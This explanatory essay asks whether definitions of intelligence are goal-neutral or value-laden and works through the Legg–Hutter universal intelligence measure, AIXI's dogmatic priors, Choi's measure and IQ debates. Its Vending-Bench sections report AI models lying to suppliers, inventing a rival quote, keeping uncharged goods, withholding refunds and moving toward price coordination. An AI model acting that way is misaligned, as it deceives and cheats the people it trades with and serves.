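# Neutral and value-laden definitions of intelligence, and what they lead AI systems to optimise

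## What makes a definition of intelligence neutral or value-laden

Definitions of intelligence differ over whether a system's goals matter to how intelligent it is. On a goal-neutral definition, a system can be fully intelligent whatever its ultimate goal, whether that is curing malaria or stealing from people's bank accounts. Other definitions treat good judgement about goals, care for others, or the upkeep of some larger system as part of intelligence, so a system that pursues a bad goal brilliantly is not fully intelligent. The disagreement is older than computers, but it has practical importance in artificial intelligence because developers train and test their systems against some standard of what they are trying to build.

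### A profitable vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 is a test in which an AI model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on long tasks, built it. The model starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and haggles with suppliers by email. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands among the difficulties in its description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*. The only headline metric is the money balance at the end of the year.

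According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six solo runs, a result that only one other model has beaten. In those runs, it lied to suppliers, kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and sold stock that it had promised to pull. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only when the true figure was in the text available to the model as it wrote, or when the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The suppliers were simulated, so nobody lost any money, but a human shopkeeper who traded like this would do real damage.

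Whether the performance counts as intelligent depends on the definition. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence, roughly, as success at achieving goals in many environments. Someone who accepts that definition has no reason to rate the model as less intelligent for lying. Someone who thinks intelligence includes a sense of what is worth doing, and at whose expense, will call the model skilled or cunning but not intelligent. In a looser usage, a system can be intelligent and still fail. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that one of its models "was very intelligent" although it had struggled to run a shop. Anthropic attributed the trouble to missing tools.

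The results give some support to the view that lying was simply bad play, but they don't establish it. GPT-6 Astra, the model that beat GPT-6 Sol, averaged $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and averaged only $9,235. Lying was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high balance. But these models differ in ability, so comparing them cannot isolate how much money deception made or lost. That would require testing the same model with and without deception. Even if deception did lose money, this would only show that the model was inefficient, and most people object to a trader who lies for other reasons.

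### Three claims behind "value-laden"

People who call intelligence value-laden may mean that calling something intelligent praises it, that values guided the choice of tasks and weights, or that the definition itself ranks some goals above others. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The values at issue are ethical ones, in a broad sense. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022), which compares IQ tests with the tests used in machine learning, takes ethical values to be considerations about which actions are more or less worth pursuing, or which outcomes are more or less worth bringing about. That excludes the standards by which scientists judge any concept, such as fruitfulness. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) takes this standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who calls a concept fruitful if it is useful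 for stating many general laws, as temperature is. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests. They dropped it after failing to find the laws they had expected to connect it with anything else, a decision that required no view about what is good for anyone.

Calling someone "intelligent" both describes and praises them, as calling them "open-minded" does. Philosophers call terms like this thick concepts. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces some of the ways people have used that praise. Aristotle argued that those who possess reason should rule those who lack it. During the First World War, American psychologists gave IQ tests to 1.75 million army recruits, and one of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to publish a racial ranking of intelligence. He later admitted that its basis was unsound. Cave takes no position on whether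 the science of general intelligence is sound. His history doesn't depend on the answer, since it concerns the social effects of ranking people by a term of praise, and a sound test could encourage such ranking too.

Value judgements can also guide the choice of what to measure, even where the finished definition praises no goal. Somebody has to decide which tasks count, how much weight each one carries and over what period to measure. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties, and that purpose influenced which abilities were worth testing. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of artificial general intelligence (a disputed term for AI that matches people across a wide range of abilities), finds that ethical values affect both where researchers draw the boundaries of the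 concept and how they measure what falls inside. Vending-Bench is a clear example of such a choice, because its score counts every dollar in the account but deducts nothing for cheating a supplier.

A definition can also contain values in its content, by ranking goals or ways of acting and treating some as more intelligent because they are better. The World Health Organization's definition of health, cited by Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, is a parallel. It defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental, and social well-being", which nobody can apply without some idea of what it is for a person to be well. Under a similar definition of intelligence, GPT-6 Sol's lies would count against its intelligence even if every one of them had made money.

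These claims come apart in practice, and short examples are enough to show it:

- A detective says that the burglar who got past the alarm is intelligent. Her standard is goal-neutral, since she is judging how well he did what he set out to do, yet the remark is still a grudging compliment.
- Psychologists use the letter *g* for a statistical factor, the shared variation in people's scores across many different mental tests. The letter flatters nobody and *g* ranks no goals. But somebody picked the tests, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li report long-standing worries that the nature of *g* may vary with the set of tests.
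- A firm could write "never deceives a supplier" into its definition of "grade B trading competence". The label is about as dull as a label can be, and the definition still ranks one way of acting above another.

The separation also helps with a passage that otherwise looks like a contradiction. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), a proposal for a new approach to artificial general intelligence, holds that no definition of such intelligence is value-neutral, because each one embeds assumptions about what is worth building, by whom and for what purpose. The paper applies this to its own proposal, and then claims that the five architectural conditions at the heart of that proposal are non-evaluative. Both can be true. A condition on how a system is put together may praise no goal whatever, while the decision that these five conditions are the ones that matter reflects a view about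 what is worth building. (Whether the five really are free of evaluation is a further question, and it turns on their wording.)

A critic who shows that values guided the choice of tasks has not shown that the resulting definition favours good ends. In Vending-Bench, for example, the decision to score money is a value judgement, but money counts the same whether or not the agent lied to get it. Likewise, a defender who shows that a definition ranks no goals has not shown how the tasks were chosen.

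### Final goals and means

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and a means is anything it does or acquires to achieve that goal. In Vending-Bench, the bank balance serves as the final goal. A low wholesale price is a means to it, and an invented quote from a rival supplier is a means to the low price. A goal-neutral definition assesses the means by how well they serve the goal and does not judge the goal itself. The orthogonality thesis, which claims that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, relies on this sense of intelligence.

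The same act can be a means for one agent and a final goal for another. One shopkeeper pays refunds because he thinks he owes them, another because refunded customers come back, and an observer could not tell them apart until refunds became unprofitable. Something similar happened in the Arena, the competitive version of the test, where several models run vending machines at the same location. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text that a model processes), since there was no clear penalty, so it considered refunds only as a cost. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, paid $655 in refunds and still won. TechRepublic also reports Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 as an Arena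 result, but Andon Labs lists it under the solo test, so it would be wrong to attribute the record to the missing refunds.

GPT-6 Sol's goal of making money from a vending machine was harmless, and the damage came entirely from the means. A definition that ranked only final goals would miss that damage, so the values in a definition's content have to cover ways of acting as well. It is also unclear in what sense the goal was the model's own, because Andon Labs supplied it in an instruction. Following that instruction for a simulated year shows that the model can work towards a balance, but not whether it pursues money for its own sake.

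Intelligence is also easy to confuse with rationality, knowledge and consciousness. Rationality is how well an agent's choices fit its own beliefs and aims, so an agent of modest ability can be more rational than a very able one that acts against its own aims. Knowledge is what an agent correctly believes about the world. Opus 5, for example, recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the American competition law, but later moved towards similar coordination anyway. Consciousness is having experiences at all, and a trading balance is not evidence for or against it.

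### Three families of definition

Most of the dispute is about intelligence as a matter of degree. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li distinguish this from intelligence as a difference in kind, which is what people mean when they ask whether there is intelligent life on other planets. GPT-6 Sol can be highly intelligent by one measure of degree and middling by another. The definitions behind these measures fall into three broad families.

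Some define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it can achieve more goals in more varied circumstances, whatever those goals are.

Others define intelligence partly as good judgement about whether one's goals are worth having. On these accounts, an agent that pursues a cruel or pointless goal with great skill is not fully intelligent.

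A more recent family of definitions is based on how well a system senses what is happening, models it, and coordinates its parts over time so that the whole keeps going. The system may be an animal, a firm or a society, so what counts as intelligent depends largely on which system has to keep going and for how long.

### What an AI system is allowed to optimise

To optimise a quantity is to make it as high or as low as possible. An AI system is *allowed to optimise* a capacity when training rewards that capacity, tests give credit for it, or release rules permit it, whether or not anybody approved it.

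A training objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase or reduce. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems, usually after training. The two can influence each other because developers look at benchmark scores when deciding what to build next. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li warn of a feedback loop in which a benchmark and a particular type of model entrench each other. Release rules are the conditions a company or government sets for releasing a system to the public.

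A benchmark can reward the capacity to bluff a supplier. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but wrote to a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for and not received. The new supplier matched the invented price. Cheaper stock means a higher balance, so the bluff improved the benchmark score. Andon Labs describes the lie at length in its write-up and plainly disapproves, but its disapproval doesn't lower the score. A training objective could penalise the same bluff and a release rule could forbid it, so training, tests and release rules may treat the same bluff differently.

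Such disagreements can involve both capability and alignment. Capability is what a system can do when set a task, and it depends on the system's equipment as well as its model. For the second phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic gave the model a customer records system and better inventory management, on the theory that it had lacked the tools to run a business properly. Alignment is the extent to which what a system pursues matches what its designers, users or others want, or ought to want. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* presents its test as a measure of capability, specifically whether a model can stay coherent and manage a business over a year.

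Under a goal-neutral definition of intelligence, GPT-6 Sol's lies are an alignment problem and don't make it less intelligent, so a developer can report progress on intelligence and treat the lying separately. If the definition's content includes values, some of what engineers call alignment is part of intelligence, and a developer who reports the $14,428 as a measure of intelligence has left that part out.

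## Intelligence as success at achieving goals

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve their goals, such as long arms for reaching a high shelf or family money for buying a house. The definition is goal-neutral because it does not restrict what the goals can be.

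Defining intelligence as success at achieving goals requires a way to tell whether a system has a goal. In a 2020 commentary on McCarthy's definition, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), took one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For Sutton, a system has a goal if people understand it better through the outcomes it tends to reach than through its mechanism. For example, someone who lives in a house can best understand its thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, whereas the electrician who repairs it has to think about the sensor and the switch. So whether the thermostat has a goal depends partly on who is asking and why.

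In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "standard model" for an engineering practice based on the same idea. On this model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people specify one and leave the machine to optimise it. Russell thinks this is dangerous, because people are bad at writing down everything they care about. He would rather build machines that pursue human objectives while remaining unsure what those objectives are. He offers this as an account of what makes a machine beneficial, and does not change the definition of intelligence. One can therefore reject the standard model as a way of building AI and still accept its goal-neutral definition of intelligence.

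### The Legg and Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) list McCarthy's definition among several that resemble their own. They looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common and arrived at one sentence, which they then turned into a formula: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that, with a little imagination,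 one can describe almost any game, problem or test this way.

A single environment would not be enough, however. Alexander (2019) proves this in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* for environments without randomness. For any agent, there is another that ignores everything it observes, repeats the first agent's actions from a list, and earns the same reward. If Vending-Bench had no randomness, a fixed script of GPT-6 Sol's orders and emails would reach the same balance as GPT-6 Sol.

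Legg and Hutter therefore add up an agent's results over an infinite number of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
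- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it. A long irregular string usually has no short program.
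- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

A program's length depends on the programming language it is written in, so K depends on the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. This machine must be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. There are infinitely many such machines, and the formula works with any of them.

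Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure computes K for every case. But the formula can still rank some agents in theory. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The program can learn something in a great many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a small weight.

Legg and Hutter write that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria" and is "in no way anthropocentric". They argue that its weights come from the theory of computation, which seems to be the same for every culture and species, whereas the designers of an IQ test have to decide which kinds of puzzle matter. The claim is right in one sense, because once someone has fixed the reference machine, no judge's opinion affects the score, unlike in the Turing test. But Legg and Hutter also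 concede that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine, and that nobody has found an elegant way to choose the right one.

### A ranking that flips

A toy case with two environments shows how this happens. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in environment A and 0.2 in environment B. Agent 2 earns 0.3 in A and 0.9 in B. On the first reference machine, the shortest program is 3 bits for A and 6 bits for B, so the weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−6) = 0.0156. Agent 1 scores 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.0156 = 0.116. Agent 2 scores 0.3 × 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.0156 = 0.052. On a second machine, the shortest program is 6 bits for A and 3 bits for B.

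| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score when K is 3 for A and 6 for B | Score when K is 6 for A and 3 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.117 |

Agent 1 is more than twice as intelligent as agent 2 on the first machine and about a third as intelligent on the second, though the agents, environments and rewards are the same in both columns. A much smaller difference between the machines would also reverse the ranking. Agent 1 scores higher only when A's program is at least one bit shorter than B's, so agent 2 scores higher even if the programs are equally long.

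Legg and Hutter have a partial safeguard. Any universal machine can simulate any other with the help of a translator program, so the values of K on two machines never differ by more than the length of the translator. A few extra bits hardly matter in a program of a million bits, but the formula uses K as an exponent. A difference of three bits, as in the toy case, changes a weight by a factor of eight, and a translator of 100 bits allows a factor of about 10^30.

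### What Leike and Hutter proved

The toy case doesn't show how serious the problem can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that it can be as bad as possible, even though Hutter co-invented the measure. They used a slightly different version of the formula, which explicitly discounts later rewards and includes a somewhat larger set of environments.

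Their proofs concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI begins with a prior, which is a weight for every environment it might be in. These weights come from a reference machine. AIXI updates them as it makes observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible Υ if it and the measure use the same reference machine, but no computer could run it exactly.

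Leike and Hutter start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else, a condition they call hell. They then construct a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all of the weight, and call the resulting prior dogmatic. With this prior, AIXI does nothing because it expects any other action to lead to hell, so it never discovers that this expectation is wrong.

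The construction gives the hell environment a probability of 1/(1+ε) and everything else a probability of ε/(1+ε), where ε is any small positive number. If ε is 0.01, a forbidden action leads to hell with a probability of about 99%. The best outcome otherwise is a reward of 1, so the action is worth at most 0.0099. AIXI therefore deviates from the policy only if it expects a reward of 0.01 or less from following it.

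If the intelligence measure uses an ordinary machine and AIXI uses a dogmatic one, AIXI can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score. AIXI can also score badly with an ordinary machine, if the measure's machine puts almost all of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, while the best agent scores at least 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. For any policy that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, there is also a machine for the measure that puts the policy within ε of the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective".

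AIXI may never recover from a bad prior, because it sees the results of only the actions it takes. In pure prediction, a system that predicts the next symbol in a sequence sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Later research has not solved this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that no theorem could prove AIXI independent of the machine, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites bad priors as the reason AIXI does not always come to act optimally.

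### The defence

The obvious reply is that nobody would use such a machine. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the choice to simple reference machines, and they expect switching between these to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. The toy case gives this some support. An agent that earned 0.95 in both environments would beat agents 1 and 2 on every machine, because it would outscore them in each environment regardless of the weights.

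Leike and Hutter prove that, over all computable environments, no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. The proof finds a point at which the two agents act differently and builds an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever for one agent's choice and 0 forever for the other's. A short program can describe that environment's rule, so the environment belongs in the sum. So if two agents ever act differently while there is still reward to earn, the first will score higher on some machine and the second will score higher on another. A strong agent's lead is secure only on reasonable machines, so the defence depends on saying which machines are reasonable.

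Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines look unnatural, but a definition of "natural" has been hard to find. The physicist Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines can imitate each other, and found that the distribution he sought doesn't exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that the trusted machine still has to be chosen. This rule might also fail to exclude the dogmatic machines. By their bounds, with ε at 0.01, seven extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, which can be very short if the policy is "do nothing".

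Instead of weighting the environments, Alexander treats them as voters, each voting for whichever agent earns more reward in it. In the toy case, each agent gets one vote. With any finite number of voters, Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that the only voting rules that meet two modest conditions are dictatorships, which here means letting one environment decide everything. With infinitely many voters there are other rules, but each needs an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that determines which sets of voters are large enough to win. Different ultrafilters can pick different winners, and no one can write down a concrete example of the non-dictatorial kind. Alexander also has to choose which environments get a vote. He adds that if rewards can be negative, the comparison ought to depend on how averse to risk we are, which is a preference and not a fact about the agents.

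### Choosing a machine in practice

Whether reasonable machines agree can partly be tested empirically. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test that a real computer can run. They generated programs at random, treated each one as an environment, and averaged an agent's rewards over the sample. Picking symbols at random produces short programs more often than long ones, so a simple average already gives short programs more weight.

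Legg and Veness first had to pick a reference machine, and they acknowledge that this choice affects how much each environment counts. A machine like Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, so a developer who wanted a higher score would make the fastest progress by working on those environments. A machine like Prolog, a language built around logical rules, would give more weight to different ones. They also considered a complex machine that resembled the real world, so that each challenge would count in proportion to the chance of meeting it. They decided that this would be too hard to build and used BF, a language with only eight symbols, in which it is easy to generate valid programs at random.

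They also made sensible choices that the formula doesn't require. They added an instruction that produces random symbols, cut off programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and threw out programs that never read the agent's actions or never wrote output.

In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected. From lowest to highest, these were an agent that acted at random, several standard learning methods, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. They call this "one data point", but note that BF was the first and only machine they tried, so they had not searched for one that gave a favourable result.

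This is decent evidence that an ordinary choice of machine can produce sensible results. It is weaker evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because every variation tested was still a version of BF. The agents were also easy to rank because they were all general learners of increasing sophistication, and the toy case suggests that rankings flip when agents have different strengths. A fairer trial would compare two agents that are good at different things, on machines as different as Lisp and Prolog.

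Legg and Veness say that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any machine if the agents can train on sample environments before the test. Leike and Hutter's AIXI gets no such practice, so the two claims don't flatly contradict each other. It is less clear whether practice would help an agent that avoids trying anything.

### The preference for simple environments

Once the machine is fixed, the formula still gives more weight to environments with short programs. Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them. They favour simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as part of intelligence. For example, almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58, but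 that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test.

Legg and Hutter distinguish intelligence from plain success. In their example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a player "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Every "yes" wins the note until the 13th, when an intelligent player says "yes" again and the man pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who had not spotted the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. The weighting in their definition ensures that such reasoning succeeds on average.

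The weighting is also Legg and Hutter's reply to a standard objection based on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which, roughly, no method beats any other when results are averaged evenly over all possible problems. The reply is fair, because they don't average evenly, but it means that one agent can be more intelligent than another on their measure only because the weights are unequal. The choice of weights is therefore part of the substance of the measure.

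In practice, the strength of the bias depends on the machine. In Legg and Veness's sample, almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five were not very interesting. But a significant share had twenty or more, and by thirty symbols many of the environments looked incomprehensible to them. A program that simulated a year of running a vending business, with suppliers who answer emails, would be vastly longer, so on any simple machine a brilliant year of trading would add practically nothing to an agent's Υ. Someone who cares about performance in such settings has a reason to want different weights.

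### What stays neutral and what does not

The measure is neutral about whether a goal is good. Its sum includes environments that reward curing a disease and environments that reward spreading it, and none gets extra weight for being worthwhile. In Legg and Veness's test, one bit at the start of each program determines whether the sign of all the rewards is reversed, so every environment that rewards some behaviour has an equally likely counterpart that punishes it. An agent that was honest whatever the rewards would lose in one exactly what it gained in the other.

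The definition is neutral between good and bad goals, but it tends to give less weight to goals that take longer to describe, because the rule for assigning rewards is part of the environment's program. "Increase the number in this account" is a shorter instruction than "increase the number in this account without cheating anybody", so it would carry more weight on most simple machines, although nobody intended this as a judgement about cheating.

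Legg and Hutter also choose to place the source of reward in the environment, and the agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible. They admit that the physical universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents, and that a more accurate framework would have a separate system that turns events into rewards. They merge this system with the environment for simplicity, and they don't let the agent control it because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum forever. An agent therefore gets no credit for aims of its own. Somebody who joined the coin game out of curiosity about how coins fall, and ignored the money, would score badly however much she learned. Sutton would infer from what she tends to bring about that she has a different goal.

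Time is the hardest part of this definition to keep neutral. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. The usual way to settle such cases is to use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. With a factor of 0.95, the steady agent has a weighted average reward of 0.90 and the explorer about 0.21, assuming the explorer's early rewards are spread evenly. With a factor of 0.999, the explorer leads by about 0.94 to 0.90.

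Legg and Hutter did not want an adjustable parameter in their definition, so they require the rewards in each environment to add up to no more than 1. As they acknowledge, this only moves the preference about time into the environments. The rewards must eventually become tiny, so what an agent does in the distant future, including any harm it does, barely affects its score. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent could do nearly as well as AIXI by memorising AIXI's moves for a long enough opening stretch and then doing anything. (François Chollet's later definition, which takes account of what a system knew beforehand, treats memorised answers differently.) Legg and Veness dropped discounting and used runs of fixed length, but the length affected the ranking. MC-AIXI came top in the long runs but not in shorter ones, because it learned slowly.

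The mathematics shows that the formula leaves several choices open and that the ranking can depend on them, but not that ethical values decided those choices. Legg and Veness, for example, chose BF because it was convenient. If someone instead makes the choices with a purpose in mind, such as by picking a machine that resembles the part of the real world where they want agents to be useful, their values enter through the choice, even though the definition contains no judgement about which goals are good.

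### Measuring intelligence without any goal

If rewards and environments cause the trouble, a natural move is to do without them. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that needs neither. He counts the independent outputs that a system can produce in response to different inputs, takes the logarithm, and divides by the length of the system's full description:

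I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

Here S is the system, N(S) is the number of independent outputs and C(S) is the description length, which for a neural network is the total size of its weights. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help describe the other.

For example, a multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its score is 6.6/700, or about 0.01. A bigger table covers more products, but its description grows much faster than the logarithm of its outputs, so its score falls towards zero. Long multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe and works for numbers of any length. Choi puts its score for numbers of n digits at 6.6n/800, which is about 0.8 for 100 digits and about 80 for 10,000 digits. He says that a system *knows* a domain if its score grows without limit as the domain gets larger while its description stays the same size, so by this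 criterion the table has only memorised its products.

Storing a network's weights with 16 bits each instead of 32 would double its score but would not affect whether the score grows without limit. Choi's verdict on whether a system knows a domain is therefore much less sensitive to how the description is measured than a ranking by Υ, which a change of three bits can reverse. But the verdict is only a yes or a no, and long multiplication, a chess engine, a large language model and a human brain all get a yes. Saying which of them is more intelligent requires comparing their scores at a fixed size, and those scores again depend on how the description is measured.

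Choi's definition also depends on choices like the ones he set out to avoid. Both N and C are relative to a domain, such as arithmetic, chess or language, and to a level of description, since a brain described by its synapses is a different system from the same brain described by its molecules. He accepts this and says that intelligence is always relative to some domain. In practice, the number of independent outputs also depends on who is counting. Most people would treat "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog", his example, as the same output, but a poet might not. An ideal judge would settle such cases by Kolmogorov complexity, which also depends on the choice of reference machine, though only up to a constant.

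Goals are harder to remove from a definition of intelligence than rewards. Choi's formula doesn't refer to correctness, so a system that gives endless wrong answers to multiplication problems could score as well as one that gives right answers. He also accepts this, and describes such a system as powerful but poorly calibrated. A source of true random noise meets the criterion too, since none of its outputs helps to predict another. Choi appeals to correctness to explain why noise is not a counterexample, but correctness in his account is always relative to a domain or an evaluator. He also thinks every knowing system must have a mechanism with a part that recognises when it has reached the goal and stops. Without goals, the formula counts noise as intelligent, and ruling out noise requires a standard for right answers, which somebody has to supply in any domain less clear-cut than arithmetic.

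## Whether any definition of intelligence can be free of values

Choi tried to define intelligence without referring to goals, but still needed somebody to decide what counts as a right answer. Some philosophers think every definition of intelligence leaves a question like this open, and that only values can settle it. Most of their evidence comes from tests on people, which psychologists have argued about for more than a century.

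### The argument and the premise that carries it

Anderson (2002), in *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence*, argued that social and political values do influence science and that they should, and research on IQ was her main case. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li restate her argument and extend it to the tests used in machine learning. Cave supplies much of the history behind its opening premise, though he doesn't argue about measurement himself. With its steps numbered, the argument is:

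1. Intelligence is a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once.
2. To define or measure it, one must decide which abilities matter.
3. That decision rests on ethical values.
4. So no definition or measure of intelligence is value-free.

Premise 1 is easy to accept, but little follows from it alone. "Weed" is also a thick term, since it both describes a plant and judges it undesirable, yet once a gardener has listed the species she means, anyone can count the weeds. Thickness does explain why people disagree about what belongs on the list. Experts don't agree on which abilities count as "intelligence", and the boundaries vary between and within cultures. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, following Anderson, think this is because people's values and interests help to set the boundaries.

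Premise 2 is hard to deny, because nobody can test every ability, so the argument depends mainly on premise 3. That premise is open to doubt, because someone might choose abilities for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as how easy they are to test or how well the scores predict one another.

*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values*, a paper on the design of scientific scales, counts a choice as value-laden only if the evidence doesn't settle it and it has morally significant consequences. The choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius has no such consequences. The choice between measuring global temperature with instruments and asking people how warm they feel does, but the evidence settles it.

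If meeting both conditions is also enough to make a choice value-laden, the designer's motives don't matter. A psychologist who picks a puzzle because it fits on one page makes a value-laden choice if the evidence left that choice open and a child's schooling depends on the result. The choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula is also open, but little of moral importance depends on it while nobody can calculate the score. The argument therefore doesn't prove its conclusion for every possible definition, but it is much more likely to hold for measures that people use to make decisions about one another.

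### Choosing and checking a test

Binet and Simon wanted to find pupils who needed special education, so their test had to work well for children who were far behind, but it could be vague about who was cleverest. According to Cave, it was not designed for fine gradations or rankings. British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones, which requires accuracy in a different part of the range. Doctors use cognitive tests to help detect the onset of dementia. Different questions suit each purpose, and no fact about the mind determines which purpose a test should serve.

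Purposes also matter when psychologists check whether a test works. One common check is predictive validity, meaning how well scores predict something outside the test. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of IQ tests, held that they are valid if they improve predictions about "a larger, more important sphere of activity". Anderson argues that somebody has to decide what is important. Psychologists usually cite health, education and work, which count as important because people value them.

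How well a test predicts an outcome does not depend on anyone's values. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes general mental ability as one of the best predictors of performance at school and at work. But this result supports the validity of a test only for someone who thinks an intelligence test should predict grades and job performance. Someone who thought it should predict who will settle a family quarrel well would need other evidence.

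The American psychologist Edwin Boring said that "measurable intelligence is simply what the tests of intelligence test" (as quoted in Fradera, 2018, *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that “general intelligence” is a human universal*). Taken as a definition, this makes it impossible for an intelligence test to measure the wrong thing, and it doesn't help us decide which tests are intelligence tests. According to one psychology textbook, a test of grip strength, shoe size or Candy Crush scores would just offer a different definition of intelligence from a test of memory and reasoning. Although Boring's definition sounds free of values, it lets whoever writes the test decide what counts as intelligence.

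### What *g* is

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Scores on mental tests follow the same pattern, even when the tests look quite different. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Spearman's *g* summarises it.

If every pair of tests had the same correlation of 0.46, a single factor could account for 46% of the variation in people's scores. The other 54% would come from abilities specific to each test and from chance. Real correlations are uneven, so psychologists use factor analysis to find how many factors they need and how strongly each test is related to each factor.

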